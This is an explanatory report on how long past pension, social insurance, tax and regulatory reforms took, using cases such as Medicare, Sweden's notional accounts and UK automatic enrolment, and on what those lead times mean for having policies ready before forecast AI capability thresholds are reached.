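# How long major institutional reforms take, and what that means for AI preparedness

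## Reform lead times and AI forecasts: what is being compared

The lead time of an institutional reform is the time from the first serious official proposal to the date the reform first works in practice, when an office pays the first benefit, collects the first tax or enforces the first rule. Large reforms of pensions, social insurance, taxation and regulation have often had lead times of years, and sometimes decades.

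Some forecasters expect artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be able to do most economically valuable work within a few years, and a few have named 2027. Others expect this decades later. A government that wants to support people who lose their income to such systems, or to inspect the systems before companies release them, needs laws and offices that it may not have. A preparedness measure is a law, institution, programme or technical system meant to be working before a given AI ability, or the effects of that ability, arrive. Whether it is ready in time depends on how long it takes to build and on when the ability or its effects arrive. There are historical records of the lead times of past reforms, but only forecasts of when AI abilities will arrive.

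### Two speeds

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), to which more than 100 experts contributed, notes that the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while a major law typically takes years to draft, negotiate and carry out. Rules can become outdated in the meantime. For instance, some current rules attach extra duties to any AI model whose training used more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have since made large gains by letting models use more computing power when they answer, which does not count toward that threshold.

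People who write reports about AI have the same trouble. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that the previous edition of the safety report, from January 2025, needed two updates that year because AI abilities had advanced too quickly for an annual cycle. They also note that four companies released major new models within 25 days at the end of 2025.

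Legislatures keep dated records, so the time they take to pass laws is the easier side of the comparison to measure. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2024) timed laws adopted under the EU's ordinary legislative procedure in the 2019–24 parliamentary term. Laws passed at first reading took 17 months on average, and those that needed a second reading took 39 months.

Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, found several U.S. AI provisions that took more than a year to go from proposal to enactment, the longest taking 664 days. They compared this with the gap of less than 100 days between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. The comparison is loose, because a new version number need not bring any ability that legislators should care about, and the provisions were examples of slow passage, so they give no average. But the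 figures probably understate how long a large reform takes to affect anyone. The 664-day provision was small, covering a National Weather Service research fellowship programme with AI as one possible topic, and the count stops on the day the law passes.

The difficulty of regulating technology in time is older than AI. Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, a paper about AI in robots and other machines, gives two names for it. The "pacing problem" is the growing gap between fast technical change and slow legal adaptation. The "Collingridge dilemma" is that a technology is easiest to shape before anyone knows its consequences, and has become hard to control by the time they are plain. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar "evidence dilemma" for AI, in which early action risks locking in measures that do not work and waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Lead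 times make waiting riskier than it looks, because a government that waits for conclusive evidence still has the whole lead time ahead of it when the evidence arrives.

### The four stages of a reform

A reform passes through four stages. During incubation, people study and debate it before a government commits to it. Enactment runs from the government's formal commitment, or its bill, to the passing of the law. Implementation runs from then to the first payment, collection or enforcement under the law. Phase-in runs from that first operation to full effect, and the law often sets how long it lasts.

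An invented example shows how the stages add up. Suppose a country wants to introduce wage insurance. The *Economic Policy Framework* from the AI developer Anthropic (2026) describes this as a capped, temporary, government-funded supplement for people who lose a job and take a lower-paid one. A worker whose monthly pay falls from 4,000 to 3,000 might get half the difference, 500 a month, for two years.

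| Stage | Begins | Ends | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incubation | March 2027: an official commission recommends the scheme | September 2029: the government commits to it and publishes a bill | 30 months |
| Enactment | September 2029 | March 2031: parliament passes the law | 18 months |
| Implementation | March 2031 | January 2033: the first worker receives a payment | 22 months |
| Phase-in | January 2033: workers over 55 only | January 2036: all workers | 36 months |

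The lead time of this scheme is 70 months, a little under six years. That figure excludes the phase-in, so a 40-year-old who loses a job in 2034 gets nothing from a scheme that already works by the definition. The scheme takes full effect almost nine years after the commission's report. The starting point matters as much as the end point. Counting from the bill would give a lead time of 40 months for the same reform, while economists may have argued about wage insurance for a generation before the commission met.

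Incubation can produce a lot of activity without producing a program that pays benefits. GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI’s Labor Market Impacts* lists six bills that members of the US Congress introduced between March 2025 and March 2026 to assess or address the effects of AI on work. Their two main priorities are better data and support for training, including pilots, and one of the bills is the Economy of the Future Commission Act. These measures mostly prepare for a later decision. Such work could settle an open question about wage insurance, for which Anthropic cites encouraging results from the United States but weaker ones from Canada and Germany.

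In the months between a law's passage and its first payment, the wage insurance office has to find out what each claimant earned before, decide how to treat part-time and self-employed people, build software, train staff and guard against fraud. Even an established programme, with its offices, staff and legal basis already in place, can struggle with this work. Unemployment insurance in the United States is a joint federal and state programme that replaces part of a worker's wage for a time after a job loss, according to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth. Many states run it on old computer systems. According to Anthropic, those systems could not cope with the number of claims during the COVID-19 pandemic, took months to deliver the emergency extensions and paid out billions of dollars improperly.

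Liu counts a government as having responded when it changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review, activates a funded mechanism or delivers material support. Announcements and preliminary consultations do not count. "First works in practice" is a stricter test, because a formal review can run for a long time before it affects anyone.

### Capability thresholds and forecast windows

The AI forecasts are estimates of when AI will reach a capability threshold, a stated level of ability at which somebody expects a risk or an economic effect to change. AI companies use the term in their safety policies. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, compared twelve of these policies. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* defines the thresholds as the points at which specific abilities would pose severe risk and require new precautions.

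How a company words a threshold can change when a model crosses it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a threshold from Anthropic's policy that a model crosses when it can do the whole job of a junior researcher working remotely for the company. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) instead proposes a threshold for automated AI research based on a given increase in the rate of AI progress. A system could plausibly replace a junior researcher for some time before progress sped up by the required amount, or progress could speed up that much while junior researchers still had work to do. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* also notes that a higher Anthropic threshold, a "dramatic acceleration" in AI development, has a fairly precise numerical definition but no explanation of how the company would measure it. A legislator who ties a duty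 to such a threshold needs someone who can tell when a model has crossed it.

A forecast window is a range of dates together with the probability a forecaster gives to a threshold being crossed within it. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20 percent chance that AI will automate AI research by the end of 2028, a 50 percent chance by the end of 2033 and an 80 percent chance by the end of 2045. The window from the end of 2028 to the end of 2045 then has a probability of 60 percent. A newspaper would probably report this forecast as "AI will automate research by 2033", which omits the 20 percent chance that it happens by the end of 2028 and the 20 percent chance that it doesn't happen until after 2045. Those two possibilities may matter more to someone planning a pension reform than the dates in between.

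### Ability, use and social effects

An AI ability can exist for a long time before it changes the way many people work. Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a system first has an ability, probably inside the company that built it; when products and workplaces widely use it; and when it measurably affects productivity, jobs or security. They note that a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

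The gaps between these dates are hard to predict. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. By contrast, ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, and Sarma and colleagues add that a sufficiently capable system might help speed up its own deployment. The example of electricity therefore doesn't guarantee extra time, but it is a reason not to assume that jobs will disappear as soon as AI is first shown to have an ability.

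The deadline for a preparedness measure depends on the event that makes it necessary. An AI model that can help design a dangerous pathogen is a danger as soon as it exists, even if nobody can buy access to it, so a rule about testing such models has to be in force before then. Wage insurance doesn't have to start until people begin to lose jobs or take worse ones. Sarma and colleagues accept that governments can wait for observed effects before activating support for workers, but only if the machinery is already in place, because the funding, retraining capacity and benefit systems take years of legislative and administrative work.

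The effects may also not be visible when they start. Liu describes a warehouse where robots take over moving goods while staff still pick, pack and check them. Everyone still has a job, so employment statistics don't change, although the hours, the pace and eventually the pay may have changed. A government that waits for the unemployment rate to move could be late by as long as such changes stay hidden.

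### The latest start date

The latest start date is the threshold date minus the lead time. For measures that respond to wide use or social effects, the date when those occur replaces the threshold date.

Suppose the invented country expects heavy job losses from January 2035. Subtracting 70 months gives a latest start date of March 2029, two years after the commission reported in March 2027. If the losses come in January 2031 instead, the latest start date was March 2025, and the scheme makes its first payment, to a worker over 55, two years too late.

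Both the lead time and the date when the job losses will begin are uncertain, and subtracting one from the other gives a result more uncertain than either. If wage insurance might take four to nine years, and the job losses might begin between 2030 and 2045, the latest start date could fall anywhere from 2021 to 2041. That range is of little use until a government decides how sure it wants to be of having the scheme ready. The latest start date is then the last date that still gives that chance, and finding it takes a calculation with probabilities. If a government already has a detailed proposal, a bill, or an agency that could run the scheme, part of the work is done and only the remaining lead time needs subtracting.

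### Why pensions, social insurance, taxes and regulators

Companies can move faster than states. Bengio and colleagues report that twelve AI developers published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, most of them built on promises of the form "if a model can do this, then we will do that". But these frameworks are largely voluntary, and Bengio and colleagues cite research that found companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. Company safety policies also cannot pay pensions or levy taxes. Four kinds of institution do those jobs, and their reforms have left a long record.

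Pensions and social insurance pay people who have lost their income because of age, unemployment, illness or injury. If AI displaces many workers, some will need support between jobs and some will leave work earlier than they planned. Some forms of support also take time to build value. Anthropic proposes investment accounts for every American. It argues that they have to begin before any disruption is visible, because savings compound and an account opened late holds little when its owner needs it. Anthropic has an obvious interest in how governments respond to AI, but that doesn't change the arithmetic of compound growth.

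Governments generally tax wages more heavily than income from capital. Anthropic argues that if AI shifts national income from workers to owners, the US tax system will therefore capture a shrinking share of the economy just as income support becomes more expensive. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes a proposal in the US House of Representatives to tax AI companies on their revenue or on tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, and to spend the money on jobs if AI causes mass unemployment.

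To enforce a rule on testing dangerous models before release, regulators need inspectors who understand the models and have the right to examine them. Sarma and colleagues stress that governments need both this technical skill and this access before models are deployed.

Delays in one reform can delay another. If the wage insurance scheme depends on a new levy on AI companies, payments cannot start until both the benefit office and the levy are working. A government can borrow to fund payments until the levy raises enough money, which is the standard advice in a short slump. If the jobs do not come back, borrowing only postpones the date by which the levy has to work.

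## How to date a reform and choose a fair set of cases

The wage insurance scheme has clear dates because it is fictional. A real reform usually has several events that could count as the first proposal, and choosing between them can change the lead time by decades. Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over, is a good test case because official records date almost every step.

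### One reform, many lengths

The table lists six possible starting points from the Social Security Administration's *Chronology of Significant Events Leading to Enactment of Medicare*. It shows the time from each one to the day President Johnson signed the law, and to the day the programme's first benefits became available.

| Possible start | To the law (30 July 1965) | To the first benefits (1 July 1966) |
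|---|---|---|
| 1912: the Progressive Party's platform endorses health insurance | about 53 years | about 54 years |
| 15 July 1935: first government health insurance bill in Congress | 30 years | 31 years |
| 19 November 1945: President Truman's health message to Congress | 19 years 8 months | 20 years 7 months |
| 26 February 1952: the Federal Security Administrator proposes health insurance for social security beneficiaries | 13 years 5 months | 14 years 4 months |
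| 27 August 1957: the Forand bill, for the same group | 7 years 11 months | 8 years 10 months |
| January 1965: the administration's bill returns to Congress | about 7 months | about 18 months |

Medicare took 11 months counting from the signing of the law, or about twenty years counting what came before, and both figures are correct. The 11 months are useful to a minister who already has a law and wants to know how soon an existing agency can start paying. According to the Social Security Administration's *History of SSA During the Johnson Administration 1963-1968*, the agency spent that time writing regulations, signing contracts with insurers, enrolling people and certifying thousands of hospitals. A minister who has only an idea needs one of the longer figures.

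Official accounts disagree about when the effort to pass Medicare began. The same agency history counts about eight years of debate before the law, starting with the Forand bill, because it was the first bill of its kind that Congress actively considered. The U.S. Senate's *Medicare Signed into Law* counts 20 years, starting with Truman.

Truman's 1945 proposal is a poor starting point for dating Medicare because he asked for national health insurance with no age limit. Medicare took 20 years if his proposal counts as an early version of it, but the program he asked for still hasn't been enacted after 81 years. A workable rule is to date a reform from the first official proposal for the same kind of benefit, delivered in the same way, to roughly the same people. This dates Medicare from February 1952 and gives it a lead time of 14 years and 4 months, with the 20-year figure noted beside it.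 The rule needs some common sense. In March 1965 a House committee replaced the administration's hospital insurance bill with a broader one, which a strict reading could treat as a new reform that became law in four months.

The measured length of a fast reform also depends on the start date chosen, though the differences are smaller. *Institutional innovation* (Galston and McElvein, 2015) traces the US Department of Homeland Security back to a bill of March 2001, six months before the attacks of 11 September. The law creating the department was enacted 20 months after that bill, 14 months after the attacks and five months after the president's own proposal reached the House.

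The end date needs as much care as the start date. The passing of a law is the easiest event to find, but it doesn't by itself deliver help or enforcement. The full effect can come a working lifetime later. Tompson (2009) notes in *The political economy of reform* that French and Italian pension reforms had transitions so long that most people of voting age at the time would escape their full effects. For someone who wants to know when help or enforcement begins, the most useful end date is when the reform first operates, with the phase-in recorded separately. A reform may still be undone after that date. Sweden cut its sickness benefits in 1991 to save money, and reversed the cuts after its finances improved.

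### Tompson's twenty reforms

Tompson's study for the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, is the more systematic of the two main attempts to learn from how long reforms take. It covers 20 attempts since 1990 to reform pensions, labour markets or the regulation of particular industries, with one broadly successful case and one less successful case from each of 10 countries. A reform counted as successful if the government adopted it and carried it out, regardless of its effect on the economy. The researchers drafted an account of each case, discussed it with officials, unions, employers and others in the country, and then revised it.

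In the more successful cases, drafting and adopting the reform took somewhat over two years on average. That figure excludes the years of study and argument that often came before a government began drafting, as well as everything after adoption. Of the four stages, it covers only enactment and the last part of incubation, so a lead time should normally be longer.

Many of the least successful attempts were hasty. Tompson names Sweden's sickness benefit cuts, an Italian pension reform of late 1994 and a French work contract for young people. The French government discussed the contract at length with unions but failed to explain it to the young. But slow preparation didn't guarantee success. Germany's attempt to free shop opening hours, Dutch rent deregulation, a Polish reform of farmers' social insurance and a Mexican labour law all followed long study and consultation but produced little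 or nothing.

Tompson also tested whether preparation time was correlated with outcomes. Outcomes were scored from 0 to 5, with up to two points for adoption, up to two for implementation and one if the attempt helped later reform. Preparation time was scored 0 for less than three months, 1 for three months to a year and 2 for more than a year. Across the 20 cases, the Spearman rank correlation, which measures how closely two rankings agree on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.553 and statistically significant. The correlation for pensions was higher (0.763), but its statistical significance was weaker. The correlations for labour markets and industry regulation alone were not significant.

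There are two reasons to be cautious about that correlation. First, the top category for preparation time includes both 13 months and five years, so the correlation cannot show that a third year of preparation helps. Second, preparation time is counted only until the government adopts the reform or the reform fails. A proposal that opponents defeat in ten weeks therefore scores 0 for both preparation and adoption, whether or not haste caused its defeat. Tompson presents the correlations as a check on the case studies that adds no new information.

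Earlier attempts at a reform may matter as much as the time spent on the last one. Cases with a previous reform effort scored 3.6 on average, against 1.4 for the rest, and all of the more successful pension and labour-market reforms followed earlier setbacks. Mexico's government failed to pass a pension reform for federal employees shortly before an election and passed it right after. Dating that reform from the second attempt would leave out part of its lead time.

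### Polsby's eight initiatives

In *Political Innovation in America* (1985), the political scientist Nelson Polsby studied eight US initiatives to find out where new policies come from. Three concerned foreign affairs: the Truman Doctrine, the treaty banning most nuclear tests and the Peace Corps. The other five were Medicare, the local Community Action Programs against poverty, the National Science Foundation, the president's Council of Economic Advisers and civilian control of atomic energy.

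As Galston and McElvein summarise the book, Polsby compared the cases on seven points:

- how quickly they happened
- whether experts or politicians shaped them
- how much agreement there was at the start on the need to act
- how visible the options were to the public
- how sharply the parties fought
- how much research came first
- whether the options existed before the decision-making began

The answers tended to fall into two types. In an acute innovation, people close to the decision invent the options as they go, there is little party conflict, and the process ends quickly. An incubated innovation starts with outside experts and advocates, often before most politicians see a problem, and reaches the legislature years later through speeches, hearings and party platforms.

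The Truman Doctrine, the US commitment to support countries under Soviet pressure, is the standard acute case. It took a few weeks, from Britain's warning in February 1947 that it would stop aiding Greece and Turkey to Truman's speech on 12 March. Medicare, which took decades, is the standard incubated case. Galston and McElvein count the Department of Homeland Security as acute and place the Environmental Protection Agency near the incubated end, with eight years between Rachel Carson's book *Silent Spring* and the agency's creation in December 1970. They place the Federal Reserve, created six years after the financial panic of 1907, in between. Lead time is measured from an official proposal, so these last two figures, which start from a book and a panic, are not lead times.

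Polsby's types describe reforms well but don't predict their speed well. Speed is one of the seven points that define the types, so "acute reforms are fast" is partly true by definition. To forecast with the typology, an analyst would have to classify a reform from the other six points before knowing how long it took. The classification also depends on the start date. In Kirkus Reviews, a reviewer of *Political Innovation in America* objected that the Peace Corps counts as incubated only because Polsby links it to much older ideas about national service. John F. Kennedy floated the idea to students at the University of Michigan in October 1960 and created the corps by executive order in March 1961. Measured from his talk in Michigan, the reform took less than five months.

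Medicare was already an old proposal when it abruptly changed government policy in 1965. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, use it as an example of dramatic change, which sounds like the opposite of Polsby's reading. Both readings are right, because Baumgartner and Jones date the policy change and Polsby dates the proposal.

### Which reforms get into the sample

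All eight of Polsby's initiatives happened, and most are famous. Fame could bias the durations either way, since people remember long struggles and sudden responses to crises but forget routine reforms that took three years. Leaving out failures has a more predictable effect, making reform look faster and more certain than it is, because it removes proposals that ran for years without producing anything.

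A study written in December 1964 would have counted Medicare itself among those failures. A House committee had voted down the Forand bill twice in 1960, the Senate had shelved a compromise by 52 votes to 48 in 1962, and negotiators from the two chambers had deadlocked in October 1964.

Research on legislatures has the same gap. *Bill Sponsorship and Congressional Support for Policy Proposals* points out that scholars mostly explain why laws pass and know little about proposals that never reach a vote. This is partly because they lack a good working definition of a "policy proposal", which is the Truman problem again. Tompson did include failures, but he chose one better and one worse case per country, which fixed the success rate at about half. His sample therefore can't be used to estimate how likely a government's own attempt is to succeed.

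Countries also differ in their veto points, the stages at which some person or body can block a reform. Tompson's cases suggest that having more veto points does not necessarily mean a longer lead time. Minority and majority governments produced about equal numbers of successful reforms, but nearly every reform failed when members of the government quarrelled over it in public. In Germany the states pushed for longer shopping hours against a reluctant central government, while in Spain the regions resisted opening up retail. A case record should therefore name who actually blocked a reform, as well as who could have.

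Tompson left out the 1960s and 1970s partly because many countries' political systems had changed so much since then that the lessons might not carry over. That is reasonable, but a sample of reforms that both began and ended between 1990 and 2008 cannot include one that took 20 years. Studying reforms that slow requires older cases, even though they may be a poor guide to present governments.

The best way to choose a fair set of cases is to set the criteria for including reforms before looking at how long any of them took. For example, an analyst might take every major pension reform that ten governments officially proposed between 1990 and 2010 and follow each one to 2026, whatever its outcome. This sample would still miss reforms that no government dared to propose, which Tompson counts among the most serious failures.

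### Counting reforms that have not finished

A list made that way will include reforms that are still pending, for which we know only a minimum lead time. Political scientists who study how laws spread between US states handle such cases with event history analysis. However, Boehmke and Skinner (2012) remark that most of this work follows a single policy at a time, and so mostly avoids the question of which policies to study.

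The simplest tool in the family is the Kaplan-Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a trial. Take five invented reforms:

| Reform | Years since first official proposal | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | began working at 2 years |
| B | 4 | began working at 4 years |
| C | 5 | still pending |
| D | 9 | began working at 9 years |
| E | 12 | still pending |

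The method recalculates the share of unfinished reforms each time a reform finishes, meaning that it begins to work. The new share is the previous share multiplied by (1 − *d*/*n*), where *n* is the number of reforms still under observation and unfinished just before that time, and *d* is the number that finish at that time.

| Time | *n* | *d* | Share still unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 5 | 1 (A) | 1 × 4/5 = 0.80 |
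| 4 years | 4 | 1 (B) | 0.80 × 3/4 = 0.60 |
| 5 years | 3 | 0 (C leaves the count) | 0.60 |
| 9 years | 2 | 1 (D) | 0.60 × 1/2 = 0.30 |
| 12 years | 1 | 0 (E leaves the count) | 0.30 |

Reform C counts towards *n* at two and four years because it was still running then. What happens to it after five years is unknown, so it drops out of *n*, and the two remaining reforms represent it.

The median lead time is nine years, the point at which the share of reforms still unfinished first falls to one half or below. Leaving out C and E would have given four years, the median of 2, 4 and 9, and treating them as finished on the day of the study would have given five. The estimated chance of finishing within nine years is 70 percent. For an 80 percent chance, a government would have to allow more than 12 years, but these five cases can't show how much more.

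The calculation assumes that a pending reform has the same prospects as others that have run equally long. That is plausible if C is pending only because the study ended, but wrong if the government has withdrawn C for good. In that case C should stay in the count as a reform that never finishes, so *n* at nine years becomes 3 and the share still unfinished becomes 0.60 × 2/3 = 0.40. The median stays at nine years, but the estimated chance of ever finishing falls. Withdrawn reforms do sometimes come back, as Mexico's pension reform did, so it is worth doing the calculation both ways. With five cases, a single date can also change the result. If D had taken six years, the median would be six. The method also doesn't correct for reforms missing from the list.

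### The coding sheet

The sheet below lists what to record for every case, with Medicare filled in as an example. An unknown date should stay blank, because a guessed date changes the length of two stages.

| Field | What to record | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Reform | Country, what it does, for whom | US; health insurance, mainly for people aged 65 and over |
| Reason for inclusion | The rule or study that put it on the list | One of Polsby's eight; famous |
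| Early ideas | First expert or party proposal | 1912, party platform |
| Start | First serious official proposal of this reform | 26 February 1952 |
| Broader forerunner | Official proposal for a larger or different scheme | 19 November 1945, national health insurance |
| Commitment | The government's formal commitment or bill | 13 February 1961, administration bill |
| Law | Date of passing or signature | 30 July 1965 |
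| First operation | First payment, collection or enforcement | 1 July 1966 |
| Full effect | Date the last main part starts | 1 January 1967, care after a hospital stay |
| Setbacks | Defeats and withdrawals, and who caused them | House committee 1960; Senate 1962; deadlock between chambers 1964 |
| Outside event | A crisis or deadline that forced action | No sudden crisis |
| Existing machinery | Agencies, records or contractors ready to use | Social Security Administration, private insurers, state agencies |
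| Status | Working, pending, withdrawn or reversed, with the date of the last check | Working, December 2026 |

For Medicare these entries give nine years of incubation, about four and a half years of enactment, 11 months of implementation and a six-month phase-in.

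## Pensions and social insurance

Medicare took 14 years, more than 13 of them to get a law through Congress and less than one to start the benefits. With pension reforms, more of the time usually comes after the law passes. People pay into a pension for decades and plan their savings around it, so new rules often require a record of the benefits each person earned under the old ones, and governments tend to spare the people closest to retirement. As a result, a pension law can take decades to apply to everyone.

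### Sweden's new pension

Sweden's old earnings-related pension, which dated from 1960, paid 60 percent of what a worker had earned in the best 15 years, up to a ceiling, and required only 30 years of work. *The Future of Retirement in Sweden* (Sundén 2004) reports projections from the early 1990s that the pension reserves would run out between 2010 and 2015 if real wages grew by 1.5 percent a year. To keep paying the promised benefits, Sweden would have had to raise contributions from about 19 percent of pay to about 24 percent by 2015, and further after that.

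A government commission reported on the problem in 1990. Its members could not agree on a reform, and suggested keeping the framework while tying it to economic growth and raising the retirement age. In the deep recession that followed, the pay on which Sweden levied contributions fell by around 10 percent. According to *The Swedish Pension Reform Model* (Palmer 2000), this fall in pay finally convinced politicians of most parties that they had to act. A new working group, with a member from each party in parliament, rejected the commission's gradual changes and published a sketch of a completely different pension in August 1992. By the rule used for Medicare, the reform starts with that sketch, because the 1990 report proposed keeping the old kind of pension.

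The new design is a notional defined contribution pension. The state credits 16 percent of a worker's pay to an account and adds a yearly return that follows average wages. At retirement, it divides the balance by a number based on life expectancy to get the yearly pension. The account is notional because the contributions go straight to current pensioners. In one of Palmer's examples, a worker reaches 65 with $494,528 in the account and a divisor of 17.45, so the pension is about $28,300 a year. Another 2.5 percent of pay goes into real investment funds that the worker chooses.

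The Social Democrats disliked those investment accounts but accepted them in return for keeping the public pension at its existing scale. In exchange for the accounts, the conservatives, who wanted a smaller public pension, accepted a total contribution rate of 18.5 percent. Five of the seven parties, which together represented over 80 percent of voters, reached agreement in January 1994, and parliament passed the first legislation that June. It left some political disputes and many details to later laws. One of the hardest issues was how to tax pensioners, who had enjoyed a special deduction under the old system. Parliament passed the law that completed the new pension in June 1998, four years after the first.

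The social insurance agency also had to build the accounts. The old pension depended on a worker's 15 best years, but the new one counts every year's pay, so the agency converted earnings files going back to 1960 and added credits for years spent looking after children. This required new computer systems. The first account statements went out in early 1999, and the first pensions under the new rules became payable on 1 January 2001. Sweden could do this fairly quickly because it already had the files. A country without them would have to estimate people's past earnings or wait for records to build up.

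The investment accounts caused more trouble. Sweden began setting money aside for them in 1995, but workers could not pick their funds until the autumn of 2000. Weaver (2005), in *Design and Implementation Issues in Swedish Individual Pension Accounts*, reports that Sweden had to delay the scheme to be sure the technology would work, and that the new agency in charge paid more than US$25 million for a computer system it never used. Some delay is permanent, because employers report individual earnings only once a year and the authorities then have to match those reports with tax returns, a process that Sundén says takes 18 months on average. That wait hardly matters to someone saving for 40 years, but it would make the records useless for a benefit that replaces lost wages.

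Parliament gave older workers a gradual transition. People born before 1938 stayed in the old system. For those born from 1938 to 1953, the share of the pension that follows the new rules starts at 20 percent for people born in 1938 and rises by 5 percentage points with each birth year. Everyone born later is wholly under the new rules. Old pensions continue for as long as their recipients live, so Sundén does not expect the new system to pay all benefits until 2040. The lead time was eight years and five months, and the phase-in will take more than four times as long.

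### Automatic enrolment in the United Kingdom

Automatic enrolment requires employers to put most of their workers into a workplace pension and pay into it, although workers can opt out. The idea came from the Pensions Commission, a three-member inquiry that Tony Blair's government set up in December 2002.

The members of the Pensions Commission had broadly agreed on their recommendations by the summer of 2004, about a year after they started work, according to the Institute for Government's *Pensions Commission policy reunion* (2010). They did not publish them until 30 November 2005, because the government had set the final report for after that year's election. *Lessons for the government's 'revived' Pensions Commission*, by Rutter, Davies and Tetlow, attributes this timing to Blair and his finance minister, Gordon Brown, who could not agree about pensions and wanted to postpone the argument.

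The commission used the extra time to persuade people. Its first report, in October 2004, set out the evidence on who was and wasn't saving, so that unions, employers and pension companies could accept the problem before anyone argued about the remedy. The commission then held public meetings around the country for about 300 people at a time. About 80 percent of attendees initially doubted the need for a higher state pension age, but the commission's members recall that people had changed their minds by the end of the day. Under the final package, employers had to contribute, unions had to accept a later state pension age, and the Treasury had to let the state pension rise with earnings again.

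The government adopted most of this in May 2006, and Parliament passed the law on automatic enrolment in November 2008. Enrolment began almost four years later, in October 2012, partly because pension companies could not serve small employers cheaply. Running a small firm's scheme cost 1.5 to 2 percent of savings a year, compared with 0.1 percent at a company the size of Unilever, so the government had to build its own low-cost provider, the National Employment Savings Trust. A new government also took office in 2010 and asked three experts to review the plan. On their advice, it doubled the earnings threshold for enrolment to £10,000.

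The phase-in of automatic enrolment lasted six and a half years. The Pensions Policy Institute's *PPI's Automatic Enrolment Day* (2020) gives the timetable. Employers with 250 or more staff went first, since most of them already ran pensions and had suitable payroll systems, and the last employers joined in February 2018. Minimum contributions started at 2 percent of a band of earnings, rose to 5 percent in April 2018 and reached 8 percent in April 2019. Both increases came about six months late. By the end of 2019 employers had enrolled 10.2 million people, but someone who joined on the first day and paid the minimum had saved only 2 percent of those earnings for the first five and a half years.

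The British reforms took 16 years and four months, from the creation of the commission to full contributions. In *Statecraft and incremental change*, Massala and Pearce (2021) ask why they survived two general elections and changes of government, when similar reforms elsewhere have often ended in conflict and reversal. Rutter and colleagues give much of the credit to the commission's work with opposition parties. Some participants at the Institute for Government's reunion thought the commission had done too little of this and had to keep going back to persuade the parties again.

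The evidence that consensus was worth the time is weaker than the reform's reputation suggests. Almost two years before enrolment began, the Institute for Government picked the reform as a success and asked the people who had made it why it had succeeded. Tompson's sample includes reforms that followed long consultation and still achieved little. Broad support at the time of a vote can also disappear. Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act by overwhelming margins in 1988 and repealed it a year later, after beneficiaries protested about how it shared out the costs (Arnold 1998, *The Politics of Reforming Social Security*).

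### The US rescue of 1983

Social Security, the US public pension, pays benefits from payroll taxes and a trust fund that holds past surpluses. If the fund is empty, the law forbids it to borrow or draw on other taxes. From 1975 to 1981, taxes fell short of old-age benefits every year.

In 1981 President Reagan proposed large benefit cuts, and Congress rejected the deepest of them. Reagan then appointed a commission under the economist Alan Greenspan. Its negotiations mostly broke down after the November 1982 elections, but a smaller group of members met in secret and reached a deal. By this time the retirement fund was borrowing from the disability fund to pay pensions. Reagan signed the reform on 20 April 1983 (Edwards, *1983 v. 2032*, 2026).

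Arnold counts two years of intense effort before the 1983 agreement, and two years for a smaller rescue that Congress passed in 1977. In his view, politicians agreed in 1983 only because they faced the prospect of missed benefit checks. The crisis therefore sped up the decision, but it still took about two years, even with a deadline that nobody could dispute.

Some parts of the 1983 US Social Security amendments took effect decades after others. To improve the program's finances quickly, Congress postponed a cost-of-living increase from June to December 1983, let the retirement fund borrow from Medicare's, and brought forward a payroll tax increase to 1984. The increase in the retirement age from 65 to 67 first affected people born in 1938, who turned 65 in 2003. The full increase applies to people born in 1960 or later, the oldest of whom will turn 67 in 2027, 44 years after the law passed.

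The American Academy of Actuaries' *Reforming Social Security Sooner Rather Than Later* (2026) notes that Congress has always phased in large benefit cuts and tax increases, and has applied cuts only to people not yet eligible for benefits. One reason to exempt people who are already eligible is that they might otherwise rush to retire before the law passed. Phasing in cuts also gives people time to adjust their plans.

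### What advance notice is worth

*How Does Social Security Reform Indecision Affect Younger Cohorts?* (Shoven, Slavov and Watson, 2021) estimates the value of advance notice of a benefit cut. It models a woman who starts work at 20, retires at 67 and decides each year how much to spend and save. She expects her full Social Security pension, but in 2035 the government cuts all benefits by 20 percent. The paper compares how she fares if the cut surprises her that year with how she fares if the government announces it in 2020. The value of notice is the payment in 2035 that would leave the surprised woman as well off as if she had known since 2020.

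For a woman born in 1975 with average earnings, 15 years' notice is worth about $8,964 in 2020 dollars, or roughly a month and a half of pay. The cut costs her $128,106, so notice makes up for about 7 percent of the loss. According to the paper, a government can avoid all of the extra cost of short notice by deciding earlier, but it can only move the main cost from one group to another.

The value of notice depends heavily on age. In the model, people borrow when they are young and start saving for retirement at around 40. Notice before that age adds no value, because it would not change their spending. People close to retirement or already retired gain more. An average-earning woman born in 1960 would pay $9,664 to know 15 years ahead. A low earner born in the same year would pay $3,793, but that is two months of her pay, compared with 1.3 months for a high earner.

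The value of advance notice also depends on the kind of change. Raising the full retirement age from 67 to 70 has almost the same effect as a 20 percent benefit cut for anyone who still claims at 67, so notice of it is worth nearly as much as notice of the cut. Notice of a payroll tax increase is worth little because the youngest workers would pay the most, and even with earlier notice they would not change their saving until a few years before the increase.

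Expecting a benefit cut that never comes is also costly. A low earner born in 1975 who saves for a 20 percent cut, and then receives her full benefits, would have gained $5,198 from knowing that there would be no cut. This mistake may be common, since people under 35 in one survey expected only about half of their promised benefits.

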